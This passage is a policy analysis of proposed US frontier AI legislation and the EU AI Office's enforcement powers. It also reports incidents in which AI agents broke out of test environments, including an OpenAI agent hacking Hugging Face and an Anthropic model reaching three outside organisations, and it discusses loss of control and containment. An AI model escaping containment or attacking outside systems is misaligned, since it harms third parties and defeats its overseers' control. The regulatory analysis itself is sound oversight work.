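Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June. It would establish CAISI in law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, CAISI would write voluntary guidelines, best practices and standards for AI security. The draft would not let CAISI require developers to adopt a safeguard.

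A text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would also legally require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. This would not in itself give the centre power over companies, just as a statutory footing would not in itself give AISI that power.

The binding duties in the Great American AI Act resemble those in the state laws. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework and follow it, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum found some differences in coverage. A company with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as a frontier developer, however large its model, but an event could count as a critical safety incident before it had hurt anyone, which the state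 laws generally do not allow.

The draft goes beyond the states by requiring each large developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI, to check whether its framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO would decide which safeguards were enough. The government would control the standard only indirectly, through CAISI's power to license IVOs and to withdraw the licence of any whose methods had become obsolete. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, nevertheless argues that this arrangement puts the government in charge of the standard.

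The same article explains why the draft does not simply pay CAISI to run the tests. It argues that nobody yet has tests that can show when a model is safe, so the science has to develop quickly and keep changing. This is a good reason not to fix particular tests in a statute, but it does not show that private auditors would develop better tests than a well-funded public laboratory.

### The FRONTIER Act: minimum requirements with a missing link

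Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers.

- Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
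- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also have to publish and follow a framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check that it did, and register with the government.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate.

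Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, only a new law could bring that model under the act.

The bill goes further than voluntary guidelines by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days of enactment. The public could comment on the regulations first, and the Under Secretary would have to review them at least once a year. Developers would still write their own frameworks but would have to meet the government's minimum requirements. This arrangement is the third of the five degrees of public involvement.

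Section 4(a), the clause that imposes duties on developers, requires a framework covering subjects such as risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but it does not refer to the Under Secretary's regulations. The fine of up to $1 million a day applies to violations of section 4. The sponsors evidently want the regulations to bind developers, because the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as having to conform to the minimum requirements. A court might infer that duty, since a minimum that binds nobody would be pointless, but a company contesting a fine could point out that Congress had left it out. Congress could settle the matter by adding a phrase to section 4(a) that requires frameworks to comply with the regulations.

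It is also uncertain how demanding the requirements could be. They must address at least the subjects in section 4(a), most of which concern how a developer makes decisions, such as how it identifies thresholds and reviews test results before a release. A modest regulation might only require a developer to explain its thresholds more fully. A stricter one might bar a framework from allowing the release of a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, unless outside testers had tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. The words "at a minimum" leave room for the stricter version, but Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the bill contains no clear instruction to set a level of protection.

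#### What counts as adequate

Under the bill, safeguards reach the acceptable level if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control.

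A developer could pass a test that weighs benefits against risk without having done all it reasonably can to reduce the risk. Suppose that medical research with a model would save an expected 10,000 lives a year, and that the model carried a 1% yearly chance of contributing to an attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives a year, which the benefits would outweigh, so the developer could pass even if a cheap extra safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%. The definition also does not specify which benefits count, and the developer will usually know most about them and have an incentive to be optimistic.

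Congress would write the general test, and each IVO would work out what it meant in practice. An applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate before granting the licence. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for how IVOs carry out assessments. These powers would give a public official real influence over the measurements, but two IVOs could still use different methods and reach different conclusions about similar safeguards.

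A developer could fail the assessment without breaking the law. After a critical report, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. The company would have to send a summary of the findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment report. A company that skipped these steps would be fined, but no clause requires a company to make the corrections or reach the acceptable level. The phrase "circumstances mandating corrective action" appears in the rulemaking section, but as part of a list of rules for licensing IVOs.

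ARI's complaint that no proposal requires a developer's practices to be adequate therefore applies to the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Publication would still put pressure on a company, because customers, insurers and investors would see that its own assessor had found its safeguards inadequate. But the company could redact details of its safeguards and anything that affected security, so the pressure would be weakest on those subjects.

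Registration adds little to the Under Secretary's power. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse it because a model is unsafe. ControlAI's proposed training licence, by contrast, would depend on a plan for reducing risk.

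#### Emergency orders

The government could impose a particular safeguard directly only if a model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and the restriction could depend on the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, the Secretary might forbid a release until the developer had added a specific control.

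A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them with a new finding each time. These orders could force quick changes at one company, but other developers would not learn from them in advance what they had to do. A politician would also make the decision, because the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them.

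The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and a federal court could review it. This would partly answer ARI's complaint about the Trump administration's restrictions on releases, which rest on unspecified criteria. But the definition of an imminent risk would still be broad.

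The bill gives little legal basis to the Under Secretary who would write the minimum requirements. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions section creates the position, while other sections give its holder a long list of regulations to write. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. The bill provides for fees to cover the cost of registration but omits the $100 million a year and the special hiring powers that the June draft gave CAISI.

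### Testing models before writing a standard

A 2025 Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would begin with testing instead. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to give Congress evidence for later decisions on regulation, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

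Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department could demand materials including source code, training data and model weights. No one could deploy such a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. By contrast, the two House proposals cap the penalty for an ordinary violation at $1 million.

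The department would attack each model with techniques at least as strong as those it expected from real attackers, and would give the developer a formal report on the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer would have to take part before deploying its model, but could still release the model if the report was alarming.

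The standard would come later. The department would send Congress a plan recommending evidence-based standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the wording reproduced on Congress.wiki. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the deadline as 360 days and notes that the recommendations could include a new agency. MIRI, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, also welcomed the bill's inclusion of nationalisation as a possible way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

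Testing first would reduce the danger of fixing poor requirements in law too early, which Anderljung and colleagues identified in 2023. It would also give officials much better access than they have under voluntary agreements. But it would delay any requirements, because Congress would have to pass a second law after receiving the plan. Until then, the department would know about dangerous models but could not require better safeguards for them.

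### The Senate negotiations

Republican Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, but they had not published a text by mid-September. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

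A duty of care binds developers but does not tell them which safeguards they need. In ordinary negligence cases, judges decide what reasonable care required after something has gone wrong. That approach adapts well to new technology and does not require an agency to predict the right safeguards. It works poorly for catastrophes, because courts cannot undo them and would have few earlier cases to learn from. A power to block releases lets the government act sooner. Without written criteria, however, developers cannot know in advance what would get a model approved, and judges have little basis for reviewing the government's decision.

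According to Stan, the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, a narrower subject than the loss of control that had dominated that summer's news. He had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety, and in September he said only that the committee might hold one.

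Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", instead signed an accord with the heads of six companies on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These commitments resemble the outside checks in the House bills but are not backed by a statute.

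### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Two proposals from late in the year respond more directly to the complaint that companies write their own rules. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs's office, says the act would set federal safety requirements for frontier AI, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs objected that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other businesses.

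The announcement lists safety frameworks among the main duties, as the FRONTIER Act does, and Maloy said the bill would give companies clear rules and bring in outsiders to check their work. The operative clauses will determine whether the bill goes further than the FRONTIER Act. It would avoid the gap in section 4(a) if it required developers to meet a public standard for their frameworks and let the regulator penalise developers that fell short. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

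In the Senate, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as regulation to ensure oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Schiff had explained one of his aims in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require all AI companies to have them.

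Monitors inside a company could see unreleased models and learn of safety problems that a yearly audit would miss. But they would do little to define what safeguards the company should have unless the law also gave them a standard to apply.

### What the developers ask for

Leading developers have also asked for federal legislation. OpenAI published a blueprint in June that would require frontier models to go through CAISI before release and have private assessors examine developers. In its marked-up commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found that the release requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with every release. The requirement would have little force if CAISI lacked the people and tools to examine a model in time.

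The institute also questioned relying on private assessors. A market for private assessments would have to grow from nothing, and there are only about five frontier developers to assess, so government assessments could be faster and more independent. The same objection applies to the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. A private market makes more sense if the number of developers grows, or if companies need so many different assessments that one public body can't keep up.

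OpenAI's blueprint also supports liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. The institute considered this liability the backstop that would give companies consequences for failing in their other duties, but found that the blueprint states only a principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard. OpenAI's plan therefore gives the government a prominent role but leaves much of the hardest technical and legal work to officials.

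Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began by calling on the industry, in a September essay, to slow the improvement of its models voluntarily. He also promised to give outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services then brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever its merits, the suit shows that agreements between competitors can be challenged under antitrust law. A government rule covering every company would not depend on such an agreement.

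In November Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. His plan would let the government intervene more readily during training than the FRONTIER Act would. A regulator could verify a waiting period more easily than the adequacy of a safeguard, because it can check dates, but someone would have to define what counts as "much stronger".

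### Capture, and the danger of freezing the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The charge deserves attention when the largest companies ask for regulation, because they already employ large safety teams and the same evaluation duty would cost them proportionately less than it would cost a newcomer.

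The FRONTIER Act limits that effect by applying its most expensive duties only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. A smaller start-up would gain an advantage over its larger rivals. The bill is more vulnerable to companies' influence over what the rules require, because officials who know less than the developers might copy existing industry practice into the minimum requirements. But leaving developers to write all the rules gives them that influence directly. Sacks's objection is therefore a stronger argument for a regulator with independent expertise than for having no regulator.

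Supporters of private verification oppose detailed government rules for a different reason. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged would not work, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than law. He favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

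The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the regulations every year. That may still be slow, because several new models can appear in a year and officials must give notice and consider comments before changing a rule. Freedman's alternative relies on competition between assessors, but this may not improve quality, because their customers are developers, who might prefer an assessor that finds few faults. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by withdrawing the licence of an IVO that approves unsafe models, though this can happen only after somebody has discovered the failure.

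### Whether federal law should override the states

Most of the opposition from safety groups concerns state law. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, override any state or local law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer laws but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. The Senate negotiators also planned to override state AI laws. Jacobs, by contrast, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections.

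The argument for a single federal law is that developers sell the same model in every state. Obernolte wants to give them clear rules, and the sponsors warn in their summary of a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Conflicting rules could force a company's safety staff to spend their time on paperwork. The three states' statutes conflict little so far because they are based on the same template. The better argument is that several states might later set different technical requirements for the same model.

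Opponents reply that Congress is offering too little in return. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI is more willing to accept an imperfect federal law, as long as it does not remove protections that states already provide or might soon add. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws, and argued for fixing the draft. The FRONTIER Act meets part of his objection by overriding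 fewer laws, but it also drops the three-year limit that would have forced Congress to reconsider.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law would apply from enactment, because the bill sets no later date for them, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California has required frameworks since January 2026. If the bill overrides that requirement, as its sponsors intend, developers could go up to a year without an enforceable framework requirement under either law. Congress could close this gap by delaying the override until the federal requirements are in force.

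States might still be able to set some safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's three protected subjects are disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, and a state law that set a minimum level of protection against biological misuse would not obviously fall within any of them. But a court could still decide that Congress meant to displace all state law in the field, and the state would struggle to enforce its rule without requiring audits or disclosure. The bill also preserves laws that apply to businesses generally. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A suit like this would have a better chance of surviving if it rested on those general laws.

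## Using powers that already exist: the EU AI Office

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, so the AI Office does not have to wait for legislators to act, whereas a regulator in London or Washington would. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate their models. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can fine developers that break the rules. The EU can already use these powers to find one company's safeguards inadequate and order better ones. Writing rules for every company is harder, because the Commission would first have to reject a Code of Practice that it endorsed in 2025.

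### What Article 55 requires

The Act's heaviest duties for models fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies wherever the company is based. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect, for example, public health or security.

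According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

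These duties go further than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, because a provider in the EU has to mitigate the risk and can break the law even if it follows its own framework. But Article 55 doesn't specify any safeguards or level of protection. For example, it doesn't say how hard it should be to get a model's help with a biological weapon, or which attackers the provider should be able to stop from stealing the model.

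### Who wrote the Code of Practice, and what it leaves open

The Act leaves that detail to codes of practice, which negotiators added to the text late in the process. The idea apparently came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 opposed untested rules for the underlying models and proposed compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the resulting Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, safety experts and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies still had a privileged position, because *Article 56* lets the AI Office invite all providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations and academics "may support the process". The Code was also voluntary,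 so the drafters needed companies to sign it, which presumably limited how much the drafters could ask for.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that before releasing such a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report on how it assesses and mitigates the risks, and that it must protect the model against theft throughout the model's life. The chapter also requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

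In its own framework, each signatory divides each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and justifies the point at which it considers the risk unacceptable. The tiers must be measurable, but the Code does not set values for them. The signatory promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable by its own criteria.

The Code comes closer to a public minimum on security. Each company chooses which attackers its defences should withstand, but these must include insiders and outside groups that are not backed by a state. Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry's more dangerous models, which is protection against states.

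Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing from the list.

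Meta still has to obey Article 55. A company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, such companies should expect more requests for information. Signatories get greater trust and, according to *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025), legal certainty. That certainty is limited because following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties.

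### How the Commission could specify more

The Commission has four ways to influence the content of safeguards under the present Act.

| Power | Condition | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether the Code is adequate | Take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which member states sit | Nobody directly |
| Adopt common rules for carrying out Article 55 | No code finalised by 2 August 2025, or a finding that the Code is inadequate; then a committee of member states examines the draft | Every provider of a model with systemic risk |
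| Request a harmonised standard | A European standards body has to write and adopt it | Nobody, but compliance creates a presumption of conformity |
| Request mitigation under Article 93 | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level | One provider |

The Commission used its power to assess the Code on 1 August 2025. It found the Code adequate but subject to monitoring and possible adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*. The Commission must keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives, so it could issue another opinion.

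Article 56 also once let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the older wording). The Act never defined that phrase, so it is unclear whether approval would have bound Meta. Legislators removed the option in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. According to the Omnibus's preamble on EUR-Lex, the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect.

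#### Common rules

The omnibus kept the Commission's power to adopt common rules, which could cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risk. The Commission could, for instance, set a minimum resistance to jailbreaks for any model that passes a given test of biological knowledge. Such rules would be the closest thing in EU law to a required safeguard standard.

The conditions are difficult to meet. The experts finished the Code in July 2025, three weeks before the deadline, so the Commission can no longer rely on the absence of a code and would have to find the existing one inadequate. The operative text of Article 56 seems to allow such a finding at any time, because its deadline applies only to finalising a code. But Recital 117 in the preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows common rules if "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable" a code cannot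 be finalised or is not deemed adequate. A company could argue that this deadline applies to both conditions and that the Commission is now too late. The Commission would probably win, since a recital cannot override an article, but litigation over its new rules might take years.

Member states could also block the draft. The Commission would have to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of national representatives, including those of France, Germany and Italy, votes on it.

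The Commission has separate powers to amend the Act's annexes without reopening the whole law. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, these powers concern technical documentation and the methods of measurement behind it. The Commission could use them to make companies disclose more about their safeguards, but not to make companies adopt any.

#### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once one exists for Article 55, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers, a presumption that the Code does not provide. The Commission can specify in its request what the standard must address.

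Standards bodies rely heavily on experts from industry, so companies would regain some of the influence that the Code's drafting denied them. The process can also be slow. In the omnibus, legislators postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, and one reason they gave was that the standards were late. Frontier models change faster than most of those systems, so a standard for their safeguards could be obsolete by the time it is published. Even a good standard would remain voluntary, because a provider could prove its compliance in another way.

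#### Orders to a single company

The European Commission can ask a provider to implement mitigation measures under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, and can fine a provider that refuses. If the AI Office suspected that users could easily get past a model's refusals and obtain instructions for making a pathogen, it would have to proceed in stages.

1. It requests the company's documentation and test results under Article 91. The European Commission's *Article 91* also lets it ask for any further information it needs to assess compliance.
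2. If that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it consults the AI Board and evaluates the model under Article 92. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, is one possible trigger for an evaluation but not a necessary one, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
3. It or its appointed experts test the model, with compulsory access that can extend to the model's weights.
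4. If the results raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request mitigation.

The company may offer its own remedy before the Commission makes a request. The Commission can then make that promise binding and declare that no further action is needed. Christoph compares this to settlements in EU competition law. A settlement is quick and draws on the company's technical knowledge, but the company again proposes the safeguard.

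Under Article 93, the Commission needs no evaluation to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign companies. The article has no equivalent clause for Article 55, so the Commission has to complete the evaluation before it can demand better safeguards, even though the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention one. The Commission could still fine a company for breaching Article 55, and the threat of a fine might be enough to get the safeguard it wanted.

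The AI Office can act faster in urgent cases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, permits interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Soares (2026) observed in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that the powers took effect days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and would use formal powers if those talks failed to resolve its concerns. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

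The largest possible fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first formal requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

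Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission was investigating the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. According to Constantin, the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the formal requests, which carry fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

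Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying, more cautiously, that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

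This is fairly quick by the Commission's standards. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. At a similar pace, any decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come in late 2027 or later, several generations of models after the ones that escaped.

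An investigation could still help set a standard. Neither Article 55 nor the Code specifies how secure a test environment has to be. If the Commission fined a company for poor containment, it would have to explain what the company should have done, and other developers would read the decision as a guide. But they would learn of the requirement only after someone had broken it, and the decision might fit one company's systems better than another's.

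### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

The Commission must first show that the Act applies to these tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the main legal question in the cases.

The companies can rely on two provisions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that Article 2(8) excludes the same models from the scope of the law. Several lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can punish a company for something that happened during testing. The exemption's purpose is easy to defend, since a developer has to be able to examine a dangerous model before it knows how to make the model safe.

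The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a different reading, in which the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The best support for this reading is that Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. If the exemption removed all development from the Act, that word would have no effect. A lawyer for the companies could answer that the duty begins when a model goes on sale and then also covers how the company built it. On that view, a model that never reached the EU market would never come under Article 55.

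Both exclusions also end once a model is on the market, and a company could hardly argue that further testing restores them. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased. The other would be the easier case for the Commission if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU.

For unreleased models, the Commission might rely on the rules on internal use. A company that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service normally counts as having placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). These rules would help with a model that a developer used daily to write its software in Europe, but much less with a model that was only being tested, particularly in the United States.

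The exemption in Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition does not seem to cover an attack on a real company by these agents, which were meant to stay inside the laboratory.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable case on released models and a weak one on models that have never been sold. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question under the current text. If the companies won, the Act's safeguards would not apply to a model before it is sold, when it can already attack outsiders, as the events of the summer showed. Legislators could close that gap by applying the containment and security duties from the start of training and keeping the exemption for everything else.

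### How far the EU goes, and whether it should go further

The EU is at the third of the five degrees of public involvement in law, but between the second and third in practice. Article 55 gives the AI Office a public but vague minimum against which to check a company's safeguards. So far the Commission has endorsed a code and asked questions about compliance, but it has not publicly rejected any company's framework as inadequate. It can specify safeguards only by ordering an individual company to adopt them, which it had not done by early December. Its priorities for implementing the Act in 2026 were largely procedural, including rules for conducting cases, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

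Most proposals to go further would have the AI Office use its existing powers more firmly. Before those powers took effect, Christoph suggested asking every signatory to show how it was meeting its commitments, so that weaknesses would be found before they became accepted practice. He also wanted the AI Office to use early dialogues to obtain binding commitments. Wilson Sonsini reports that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have called for strong enforcement. The think tank Pour Demain wants a much larger supervisory staff.

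These measures would give the Code more weight, but they wouldn't change companies' risk thresholds unless the AI Office was willing to declare some of them too high. Routine requests would at least let it compare the thresholds. If most developers stopped at a similar level of biological risk and one accepted more, the AI Office would have a sound basis for questioning the exception. Comparison wouldn't help if all of them had settled on the same lax threshold.

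EU legislators have shown that they can write a more demanding rule. The July omnibus bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the systems lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this reliably. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It defines the result that the safeguard must achieve but lets the company choose the technique. A similar clause for help with biological weapons would be more specific than the current duty to "mitigate", but harder to apply than this ban, because testers can recognise a forbidden image more easily than they can tell whether an answer gives an attacker meaningful help.

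The industry's main objection, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports, is that the Act already slows innovation by making companies spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. This is a fair complaint about a general increase in paperwork, but a weaker one about a minimum level of protection for a handful of very large developers, most of which have already promised to manage the same risks. A clear threshold could even reduce their legal work, since they currently have to guess what the AI Office will consider adequate.

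A more practical danger is that the United States would retaliate. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission enforced its rules on digital markets. Both companies now under scrutiny are American. The EU has a larger market to bargain with than Britain, but national governments that feared new tariffs could vote against common rules in the committee.

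The timing is another argument against common rules. The Code is less than 18 months old, and companies built their frameworks around it. If the Commission found the Code inadequate, it would in effect be punishing the companies that had cooperated, because signatories would lose their agreed way of showing compliance while Meta, which never relied on the Code, would lose nothing.

Revising the Code would avoid much of this. Article 56 already requires the AI Office to encourage the Code's review and adaptation, and a new version could include minimum thresholds for the four named risks and a standard for containing models during tests. Signatories could refuse to accept it. The Commission could then declare the old version no longer adequate and threaten to write common rules instead. Companies would take that threat seriously only if they believed that member states would support it.

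## Writing requirements that can be tested and kept current

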